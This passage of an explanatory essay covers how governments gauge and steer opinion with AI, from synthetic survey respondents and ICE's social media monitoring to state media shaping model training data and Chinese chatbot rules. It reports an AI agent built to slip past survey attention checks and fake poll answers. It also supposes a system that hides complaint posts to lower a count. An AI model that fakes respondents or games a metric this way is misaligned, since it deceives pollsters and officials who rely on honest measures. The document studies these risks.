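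A ministry testing a message also needs to know how much it would change people's answers. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans under each condition, then compared the simulated groups. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Many of the experiments were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have remembered their results.

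A high correlation shows that the model is good at telling larger effects from smaller ones, but the sizes can still be wrong. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1, but a ministry relying on those predictions would expect four times the effect it got. The 70 experiments also differed in subject and design, and telling a strong effect from a weak one across such a varied set is probably easier than choosing between two drafts of the same vaccination letter. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that an LLM's answers may look like those in a real survey without giving the right effects.

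Synthetic respondents also vary too little. People's answers change with what happens to be on their minds, but *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer every time it was asked certain questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that synthetic answers bunch towards the middle of the scale, while people more often strongly agree or disagree. A ministry relying on them could miss a furious minority. The researchers also used synthetic respondents to work out how attitudes predict performance, but the formulas from most of the models failed when applied to real people.

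Even when a synthetic sample gets every question right on average, the individuals in it may be unlike any real person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes this problem, and an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose that half the public trusts the health service and half intends to have a vaccination:

| | Real people | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
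| Trust the service and intend to have the vaccination | 40% | 25% |
| Trust the service but do not intend to | 10% | 25% |
| Distrust the service but intend to | 10% | 25% |
| Distrust the service and do not intend to | 40% | 25% |

The real and synthetic samples both give the correct 50 per cent on each question. But among real people, four in five of those who trust the service intend to get vaccinated, compared with one in five of those who don't trust it. Among the synthetic respondents, half of each group intend to. A ministry relying on the synthetic sample would conclude that trust is unrelated to vaccination.

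Synthetic respondents represent the public poorly by the wartime standards. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers cluster around the opinions of younger, liberal people in rich Western countries. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites a finding that the answers can also change with the order and labelling of the options.

Adding more personas does not help, because they all share the model's errors. Home Intelligence's regional officers also shared some biases, but they at least talked to different people.

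A persona can't lose its job or be arrested, so fear won't stop it from giving bad news, as it might a wartime informant. But an official can keep testing their own draft on different personas until the reactions are friendly, whereas Home Intelligence did not write the campaigns it assessed. The model's developers may also have limited what it will say. According to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Chinese developers must exclude any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is "illegal or undesirable information". A model trained under that rule would probably be poor at simulating an angry citizen.

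### Reading what people post

A government can use software to read what real citizens write instead of simulating them. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has planned to do this on a large scale. The *Christian Science Monitor*'s *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'* (2026), an investigation with the University of California, Berkeley, found that the agency wanted real-time monitoring of nine platforms, including Facebook, X and Reddit, and daily reports from contractors on "negative references to ICE". YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that a Virginia company, Amivero, won the contract in September 2025. The contract is worth up to $8.19 million over three years and provides about 15 full-time staff, too few to monitor nine platforms without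 software to select posts.

ICE says it is looking for threats. An earlier, undated ICE plan says that threats to the agency's leaders, staff and buildings had increased over two years, and that some had led to attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. Any police force would want to know about such threats, but in the same plan ICE also asked for the total number of negative references to the agency alongside the totals for threats, and most criticism of an agency threatens nobody. According to YAC News, the privacy assessment that ICE approved in August 2025 describes narrower searches, built on keywords associated with threats. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, denies conducting mass surveillance.

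A count of negative references is a weak measure of public opinion. People who post about an immigration agency are as self-selected as people who wrote to newspapers in 1940. The count also records posts rather than people, so 10,000 extra complaints could come from 10,000 citizens or from 100 who each posted 100 times. An independent survey could show which. Bad news would certainly reach the agency, because it is paying a contractor to find it, and the greater danger is to the people who express it.

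### Reports on groups and files on individuals

Home Intelligence's weekly report was about groups. It wanted to know that people in the Midlands were worried about coal, and seldom needed to know which people. But its reporting was not fully separate from security work, since the Nottingham office passed rumours to a security officer.

Under the ICE plan, the same contractor would supply both kinds of information. Besides the daily statistics, it must provide, on request, a file on anyone identified as a threat, with their name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, employer, vehicle and criminal record where available. It must also provide psychological profiles and recover deleted posts, and its searches must never reveal that ICE is involved. However, it may use only public material and may not interact with the people who posted it.

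Officials can move quickly from finding a post to confronting its author. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) describes how two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a New York content creator, while she was working at a polling site in June. They gave her a written warning about a post naming the agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to remove it. She refused. The department later alleged that she had posted the agent's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not been charged.

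Errors that hardly matter in a report on groups can do great harm in files on individuals. Suppose people write a million posts about an agency, and 100 of them are real threats. Software catches 90 of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other posts, or 9,999 harmless ones. The estimated share of threatening posts would be off by only about 1 percentage point. But more than 99 per cent of the 10,089 flagged posts would be harmless, and each of those could lead to a file on its author.

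Human readers would not settle every case either. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) quotes a Bluesky user who responded to an ICE-related shooting with "Burn ICE to the ground." One reader might read this as a threat to a building, and another as a demand to abolish the agency.

That user is one of four who sued the government on 16 November 2026. Their case is about subpoenas, not the monitoring plan itself. Prosecutors sent these legal demands for information to Bluesky, X and Meta to learn who was behind anonymous accounts. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), a statement from the civil liberties group representing the users, cites 35 such subpoenas and suggests that the true number is much higher. The users argue that the investigation retaliates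 against lawful speech and violates constitutional protections for free expression and against unreasonable searches.

In a statement to Robinson (2026) for *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, ICE called any allegation that it was trying to "squash" free speech "categorically FALSE" and said that it investigated all credible threats. The court will hear arguments on 6 January 2027 about whether to pause the investigation.

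### Sentiment monitoring in China's minority languages

China's government is trying to extend automated monitoring to languages that its existing systems process poorly. Ryan and colleagues found that commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, perform badly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. China has only about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, so companies have little reason to improve the models, and the state is paying for the work itself.

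In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. One of its research priorities is to judge sentiment from posts, including pictures, emoticons and video. It hopes to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, give early warning and help officials decide what to do. The laboratory justifies this monitoring as a way to maintain ethnic unity, which it presents as a goal common to everyone. It says that people with ulterior motives spread false information to undermine that unity.

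The evidence comes largely from the laboratory's own website, procurement notices and official statements, and Ryan and colleagues call it "necessarily partial". It shows what the state wants and is funding, and that some systems have reached testing, but not how accurately they identify Tibetans' moods or what officials do with the results.

In principle, Beijing could use a model that understood Tibetan to find complaints that Chinese-speaking officials never hear. But the authorities have detained Uyghurs arbitrarily and on a large scale, so a cheerful post in Uyghur is no better evidence of contentment than praise for Hitler in an SD report. Reading the posts more accurately would not solve this, because people decide what is safe to write before they post.

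### Surveys that machines can answer

A survey ought to provide the outside check that social media monitoring lacks, but only if real people answer it. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), by the political scientist Sean Westwood, describes an AI agent he built to complete online questionnaires. The agent keeps to an invented age, background and level of education, keeps track of its earlier answers and adjusts its vocabulary to match the persona. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks, which researchers use to weed out careless or automated respondents.

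Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. So few were needed because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of 1 percentage point is 15 people, so adding 16 false responses for the other candidate would reverse it.

Shifting a less evenly balanced result takes more false respondents, but it is still cheap. Suppose 600 of 1,500 people, or 40 per cent, are satisfied with the government. Adding 100 false respondents who all say they are satisfied raises the figure to 700 of 1,600, or nearly 44 per cent, for about $5. An operator would also have to get the agents past the survey company's registration checks. The experiment shows that such fraud is possible, but it does not show that anyone has used it to distort a published poll.

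Money may be a more common motive than politics. Online surveys often pay a dollar or more, so a person running many AI agents could profit without caring about the results. The agents would probably give ordinary answers and gradually replace human respondents without the pollster knowing.

Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) that about a third of the participants they asked on one online platform said they had used AI to help write survey answers. AI-written answers also tended to be more alike and more positive than answers written by people before ChatGPT was released. A ministry that relied on them would underestimate public discontent.

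Pollsters can make fraud much harder by choosing addresses at random and inviting those households, because one operator cannot then volunteer a thousand times. They can also send interviewers to the door, as the Wartime Social Survey did. Both methods cost more and take longer, and interviewing in person brings back the problem that researchers found in Memphis in 1942, where people's answers depended on who was asking. But slow surveys have become more valuable as a check on other measures of opinion, because AI has made the fastest surveys less trustworthy.

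### When people know that someone is watching

People who think the government is reading their posts may publish fewer critical opinions for fear of retribution. *Stop the Chill* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for banning police use of mass sentiment analysis, warns of this effect and gives examples of monitoring aimed at both sides of politics. In one, from 2021, a unit of the US Postal Service tracked right-leaning accounts discussing protests against lockdowns.

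Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Reading an encyclopedia is different from criticising a government, but it is less risky, so critics might be expected to react at least as strongly.

Silence of this kind makes the public look more contented. Suppose that 40 per cent of people disapprove of a government, 60 per cent approve, and both groups are equally likely to post about it. Four in ten posts are then negative. If half the critics stop posting because they fear a visit from the police, the negative share falls to 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 25 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind, but an official would think the public mood had improved markedly and might credit the latest campaign. The government would also lose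 those critics' warnings about its next mistake. In 1940 the Ministry of Information heard within days that people resented the Silent Column, because most of them were still willing to say so.

A government that wants accurate reports on groups has a practical reason not to keep files on individuals, because the files make people afraid and their fear makes the reports less accurate. Promising not to misuse the files only partly solves this, because people respond to what they think will happen to them and can't check whether the government will keep its promise.

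### When a better score becomes the goal

A different problem arises when officials reward a system, or one another, for improving the measured mood. Suppose a city receives 10,000 angry posts a month about its water supply and tells an AI system to reduce the number. Replacing the pipes would end 6,000 of the complaints after a year, while hiding critical posts would remove 9,000 by tomorrow. If the system can do either and its only instruction is to lower the count, it will hide the posts. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the wrong thing was rewarded, as with the chatbots that became less accurate when researchers trained and instructed them to persuade.

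China already has many of the parts of a system for monitoring and controlling opinion with AI. Ryan and colleagues describe censorship software that scans huge numbers of posts and deletes banned ones within seconds, though it still relies on human reviewers for difficult judgements. The platform planned at Minzu University would combine monitoring with control. If officials used the same system to delete complaints and measure sentiment, the sentiment score might improve only because complaints had been deleted.

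Persuasion could distort the score in a way that is harder to detect. If a chatbot convinced people that their water was fine, they would sincerely tell a pollster so, and the survey would accurately record their opinions even though the pipes still leaked. Human officials can also be tempted to improve a score without fixing the problem, as the American command's dispute with the CIA over enemy strength in Vietnam showed.

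The remedy is to check the score against measures that the AI system can't alter by changing what people say. For a water supply, these include laboratory tests and the number of homes without water. For morale, they include attendance at work, coal output and completed vaccinations. A British official in 1941 whose only task was to reduce complaints about people eating in restaurants would have had less reason to improve everyone else's food.

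## How are governments already using AI to steer opinion?

Governments rarely publish how they steer opinion. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies that caught people using their products for it, and from researchers who asked many models the same questions and compared the answers. This evidence is much stronger on what governments are doing than on whether it has changed anyone's mind.

### Fake accounts

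The fullest description of a working operation comes from regular status reports that a user asked ChatGPT to polish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user's account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The reports covered "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad.

According to one draft, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and other drafts mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The drafts described thousands of accounts, many fake, with millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with models that ran on their own computers. The user named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download. An AI company can refuse a request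 or close an account, but it can do neither when the police run a copy of the model on their own computers.

In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians under the names of invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

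OpenAI then looked for the campaign online and found that hardly anyone had seen it. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. By the user's own count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days, so OpenAI probably missed some posts. But the unit's wider results were also poor. Of its more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150, or 0.3 per cent, had received over 300 shares or comments.

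Those figures cover only foreign platforms. OpenAI could not measure the millions of posts inside China, where the operators could also censor the replies. Shares and comments are also the wrong measure of a campaign meant to silence someone, which can succeed without an audience. The user claimed that operators had insulted the dissident Hui Bo on X until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account and that a search for his name brought up impostors instead.

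Some of the pressure was physical. The user described officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and the arrest of a young woman suspected of a pro-Taiwan post. According to several drafts, critics had posted less or given up. Those would be real changes in behavior, but the people making the claims were reporting their own successes and had good reason to exaggerate.

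Governments can also hire contractors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team that probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as ordinary Americans, blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories. They also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. A separate group, whose employer OpenAI could not identify, produced cartoons about American tariffs. Most posts from both groups drew little or no response.

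OpenAI has an interest in this story, because it needs data centres and benefits if complaints about them seem to come from abroad. It does acknowledge that the operators exploited concerns Americans already had. Its evidence is also limited, because it sees only what people type into its own products. Careful operators who use only local models would not appear in its reports, and they may also be better at finding an audience.

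A Russian case in the February report suggests that audience size matters more than the writing. Someone connected with Rybar, a Russian network of social media accounts, had ChatGPT write seven comments from a single prompt, and six appeared on X under different names. One comment, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

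Rybar is also the closest of these cases to wartime persuasion at home. Its main Russian-language channel on the messaging service Telegram has about 1.4 million subscribers, and the network used Telegram to post some of the Russian text ChatGPT generated. But OpenAI traced the work to Rybar and not to a government office, and view counts don't measure what Russian readers thought of the posts.

### State media in the training data

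A government can also influence a model through the web text that companies use to train it. A state that fills the web with its own version of events and deletes other versions changes what models learn. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in six studies, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*.

Researchers first compared the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher for documents about politics, reaching almost 24 per cent for one political search term. Only 12 per cent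 of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording had spread to other parts of the web.

Companies do not disclose exactly what text they train their commercial models on, so the team tested whether the models had memorised phrases from state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so their training data probably included the state's text.

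In the third study, an experiment, researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, a small model that had seen little Chinese, using one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. Then they asked it about China's leaders and institutions. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two sets had weaker effects.

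When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. After further training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer was that China was a democracy. Training on the same amount of ordinary web text did not change the original answer.

Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They picked the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, but only about half the time on questions unrelated to China. Their fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

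The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. The pattern held when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese.

Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own". People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, without instruction from the state. The Llama experiment is the best evidence against that explanation, because scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text. But it used a small model, and 6,400 articles would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data. Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without state media and compare the two versions.

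The problem persists in newer models. Messing (2026), a co-author of the study, repeated parts of it on current models and found that less press freedom went with more favourable answers across 38 countries, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models had also memorised more of the state's phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, so asking it questions in English does not avoid the slant.

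Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. Officials wrote most of this text for newspaper readers, and it ended up in the models' training data. But a government that now understands the effect has a reason to publish more and to keep it free, while independent newspapers charge for access or sue to stop AI companies from using their work. The researchers expect the most influence where a state publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that few people elsewhere use. They also examined vaccination schedules in dozens of countries and found signs that public health agencies can influence models in a similar way, so a government could use the method to promote immunisation as well as to praise a leader.

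### China's rules for chatbots

Chinese law regulates the content that generative AI produces. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require any company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The measures forbid content that promotes terrorism, as many countries do, but also content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment, and the government can block foreign services that do not comply.

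Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that a company preparing for that assessment must submit at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that will make its model cut an answer short. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite reports that companies also prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

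*Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, contains 31 criteria for what an AI model produces. In sample test questions, apparently from the committee behind the standard, promoting democracy in Taiwan counts as a threat to national unity. But it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its companies compete so fiercely, according to a translators' note in the English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (CSET, 2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University.

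The rules can affect people in other countries, because foreign developers build products on free Chinese models. In a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found some official guidance in all of them. One was Abeja, a Japanese company that has received government grants and builds on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked its model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it once replied in Chinese, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government."

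NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims built on a DeepSeek model, gave a balanced answer when researchers asked in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When they misspelled "its" as "it's", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. The developers had apparently masked the DeepSeek model's original guidance without removing it.

Other states may find such a model convenient. A university in the United Arab Emirates built one on Qwen2.5, and the researchers tested it with questions about abuses in prisons that the country had run in Yemen. Its English answers gave the facts, but its answers in Arabic, the language of most Emirati citizens, described the same information as unreliable. The test cannot show whether an official asked for that difference or whether it came from the model's Arabic training text.

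These examples show that guidance can survive retraining, but not how often it does. The researchers repeated a question three times when an answer looked doubtful, and answers varied with the language and wording. Their evidence of hidden instructions is weaker. They started a Qwen model's reasoning with a sentence about needing to remember what its training had taught it to say about China. The model continued with a list of rules, such as avoiding negative statements. Because a model continues whatever text it receives, it may have invented the rules to fit the sentence.

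### American rules for what the government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that put conditions on the models the United States government buys. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the order blamed diversity, equity and inclusion principles for "the suppression or distortion of factual information". In a well-known example from 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones.

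The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This exception resembles the distinction between covert and overt persuasion, because it allows a slant the user can see.

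The American and Chinese governments have very different powers under these rules:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Language models that federal agencies buy, apart from national security systems |
| Main political requirement | Uphold "Core Socialist Values" and do not harm the nation's image | Do not intentionally build in hidden partisan judgements |
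| Check before use | Security assessment by the state's rules, and filing with the authorities | Documents from the seller, with more detail if the agency wants it |
| Penalty | Suspension of the service, police sanctions or prosecution | Loss of the contract if the seller refuses to correct a problem |
| End date | None given | December 2027, unless the budget office extends it |

An American company that ignores the memo can still sell its chatbot to everyone else, while a Chinese company that ignored the 2023 measures could lose its whole domestic market.

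Hickok (2026) objects that the American memo lets sellers evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable or before extending them. The neutrality test is also open to dispute, because the order that demanded it named one set of political ideas as the problem. An official who shares that view may notice slant toward those ideas more readily than slant against them.

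Ball and Hackemann treat the order as part of a longer history of political pressure on AI companies. They argue that the techniques that stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, so better safety methods give censors better tools. Federal contracts could affect the public indirectly if a company found it cheaper to sell one version of its model to everybody. This effect would be hard to detect, because companies revise their models often and for many reasons.

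### Does low engagement mean that steering fails?

Few people saw the Chinese posts that OpenAI traced, so the posts cannot have persuaded many, and they provide little evidence of how readers would have reacted. AI can write posts for a new fake account, but it cannot easily give the account followers or a reputation. Lack of exposure also weakened the covert campaign on basic income that Velez and colleagues tested.

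People bring their questions to AI assistants and usually want an answer, so they are more likely to consider a slanted reply than a stranger's post. This is a good reason to worry more about training data and state rules than about fake accounts, but it is an inference, because Waight and colleagues measured what models wrote, not what readers came to believe. The large effects in persuasion experiments came mostly from chatbots that argued a case for several minutes, and a flattering paragraph about a parliament would probably have a smaller effect.

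A natural experiment could help settle the matter. If a government ordered a change to a popular assistant on a known date, researchers could compare that assistant's users with similar people who used another one, provided someone had surveyed both groups beforehand. Economists made a similar comparison using the 1933 change in control of German radio. Without such a comparison, a government could mistake existing agreement for the effect of its assistant, because people who like the official answers may be the ones who keep using it.

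The effect would probably also depend on whether people could check the answer, as seems to have been true of Japan's wartime communiqués. A Malaysian who asks NurAI about Xinjiang has little to compare the answer with, but if a chatbot told the same person that food had become cheaper, they could check the prices in the shops.

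## Does a cooperative goal make steering legitimate?

A government has a better case for steering people towards vaccination or saving fuel than towards admiring its leader. Some goods exist only if most people help to provide them, and many people will help only if they think others are helping too. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested this in a 2001 laboratory experiment by asking participants how much they would pay into a common fund for each average amount the others might pay. About half would give more if the others gave more, and almost a third would give nothing whatever the others gave.

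Someone willing to save coal may therefore burn it because they wrongly think their neighbours are doing so. Correcting the mistake can help. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found in 2020 that most young married men in their Saudi sample supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told them the real figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose by about 9 percentage points. A 2023 survey experiment in 23 countries found that telling people accurately how many others would accept a COVID-19 vaccine made them slightly more willing to have it, though the survey measured only intentions.

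### An honest figure and an inflated one

Suppose a town of 1,000 households has to save coal. 400 households will save whatever the others do, and 200 never will. Another 150 will save if they expect at least 30 per cent of the town to, and the remaining 250 will save only if they expect a higher share. At the start, everyone guesses that 35 per cent are saving. In fact, 550 households (400 + 150) are saving, or 55 per cent.

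The council can publish the true figure or claim that 90 per cent are saving. What happens next depends on the 250 households that are waiting:

| Share the 250 households are waiting for | Saving after a true report of 55% | Saving after a false report of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 800 |
| 60% | 550 | 800 |
| 85% | 550 | 800 at first, then 550 or fewer |

If the 250 need to see 50 per cent participation before they join, telling them the truth is enough to bring them in. They can then look around and see that they were right to join.

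If the 250 households will save only when 85 per cent of households do, the false report persuades them to start, but the real share reaches only 80 per cent. They drop out when a newspaper eventually shows that the town is burning too much coal for 90 per cent of households to be saving, and the total returns to 550. It may fall further, because people now know that the official figure was false but not what the true one is. If they guess 25 per cent, the 150 households that needed 30 per cent also stop, leaving only 400. The council could then publish the true figure, but people would have reason to doubt it because the previous one was false.

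The middle row is the hard case for anyone who thinks officials should never lie. There, telling the truth changes nothing, but the lie brings in 250 households, and the real share of 80 per cent is high enough to keep them. But the council would rarely know it was in this position, because it would have to know what each household was waiting for. It could also avoid lying by asking households to promise to save if at least 60 per cent of the town makes the same promise. In this example 800 would sign, and the council could truthfully announce that number.

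AI makes the dishonest method easier. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, warn that automated posts could make an idea look more popular than it is, which matters because people tend to conform to the views around them. A chatbot could also give each household the figure that household was waiting for, perhaps 50 per cent to one and 85 per cent to the house next door, and this might work until the neighbours compared the figures.

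### Tests of legitimacy

In the coal example, the lie is judged by its results. Philosophers have also asked whether a method of influence that works can still be wrong for a government to use.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not openly declare the principle behind it. In *Nudge* (2008), their book on steering people's choices without compelling them, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein similarly wrote that a government should not choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The inflated coal figure fails this test because it stops working as soon as the council admits to it.

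Kant saw that this test has limits. A ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything, so openness does not prove that a policy is just. China, for example, publishes its rules for chatbots. Officials who never have to defend a policy can also persuade themselves that they could. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens therefore distinguished between a government that announces the kinds of influence it uses and one whose influence a watchful person could spot in each case. A general announcement would do little for someone using a slanted AI assistant, because they still could not tell which answers the government had affected.

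Sunstein later proposed a test of method, under which an attempt to influence someone is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. One objection is that this would count much ordinary persuasion as manipulative, including Kate Smith's tired voice during her bond marathon. A more troubling objection came from the philosopher Moti Gorin, who argued in 2014 that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons. A chatbot that makes 37 factual claims in a conversation does appeal to a person's reasoning. But if all 37 come from one side of the question, the person has no time to check them and little chance of noticing what is missing.

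Thaler and Sunstein also required that people be able to avoid the steering easily. An easy opt-out can destroy a public good if too many people use it, which is why governments make taxes compulsory. Even John Stuart Mill, who opposed compelling people for their own good, accepted in *On Liberty* (1859) that society could make them bear a fair share of the common defence. This justifies compelling people to act, but not steering what they believe. People can see what a rationing law requires, and they can campaign for its repeal while obeying it. Covert persuasion does not compel them to act, but it interferes with their judgement about whether they should.

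It also matters who chose the goal. Jürgen Habermas held that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. No government at war can wait for that, and an elected one can reasonably say that voters gave it authority to set goals. Bernard Williams argued more narrowly that people's acceptance of a government's power does not justify that power if the government used it to coerce them into accepting it. His principle is hard to apply because every state educates its citizens, and some of their loyalty comes from their schooling. But a similar worry applies to persuasion. If a government used a covert chatbot to convince people that a war was necessary, it could hardly cite the next poll as proof that they had consented.

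### Low morale as evidence

In the spring of 1942, the Office of Facts and Figures, which the Office of War Information soon absorbed, surveyed about 1,000 Black New Yorkers. Its report, *The Negro Looks at the War*, found that nearly half thought they would be treated no worse under Japanese rule. Respondents also complained of discrimination, including in jobs and the armed forces.

Black leaders had already told the government much the same. At a conference in New York in January 1942, William Hastie, a Black lawyer who advised the secretary of war, proposed a resolution that Black Americans were not wholeheartedly behind the war effort. It passed 36 to 5. Black Americans had clear reasons for their reservations, since the Army put Black soldiers in separate units, the Navy accepted Black recruits only as mess attendants until June 1942, and many defence plants would not hire Black workers.

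If morale is judged by conduct, Black morale may not have been low. About a million Black Americans served in the armed forces during the war, and the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a Black newspaper, ran a popular "Double V" campaign for victory over the enemy abroad and discrimination at home. Because of conscription, the number who served is weak evidence of willingness. But the survey measured only opinion, and the respondents had good reason to be gloomy.

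The Office of War Information responded with *Negroes and the War*, a pamphlet by the Black journalist Chandler Owen, and distributed about 2.5 million copies. Most of its 72 pages showed photographs of Black Americans' achievements, and Owen argued that Black Americans had far more to lose under Hitler. He was right, but his argument didn't address the grievance of someone an aircraft factory had refused to hire. Black critics complained that the pamphlet overlooked discrimination, while Southern congressmen attacked it as propaganda for racial equality. The pamphlet helped lead Congress to cut the office's domestic budget in 1943.

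The pamphlet does fairly well on most of the tests. It was openly official, it gave reasons, and anybody could throw it away. It does worse on the question of who chose the goal. Many Black Americans wanted to defeat Germany and Japan, but most of those in the South could not vote and had no say in the decision to fight for democracy with a segregated army. Persuasion can therefore be open and largely truthful but still be the wrong response to a survey's findings.

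A better response was to open factory jobs to Black workers. In June 1941 Roosevelt had banned discrimination in defence industries after the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a march on Washington. The Black share of war production workers rose from about 3 per cent in early 1942 to about 8 per cent near the end of the war. The labour shortage accounts for much of that rise, but the economist William Collins found in 2001 that the committee enforcing Roosevelt's order had also helped.

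The low morale that worried officials was mainly evidence of discrimination. Talking those New Yorkers out of their complaints would have improved the next survey's results but left the discrimination in place.

### Canada's pandemic plan

On 8 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the headquarters that runs Canada's military operations issued a plan for domestic information operations, the military term for efforts to influence, and sometimes deceive, people during a conflict. *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021* (Boudreau, 2022) quotes the plan's objectives, which were that Canadians be "deterred from participating in Civil Disobedience", that civil order continue, and that the public comply more fully with measures against the virus. The plan read as if its writers had adapted a template from the war in Afghanistan, since it called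 for "village assessments" and for units to prepare to deploy loudspeaker vehicles and portable radio stations.

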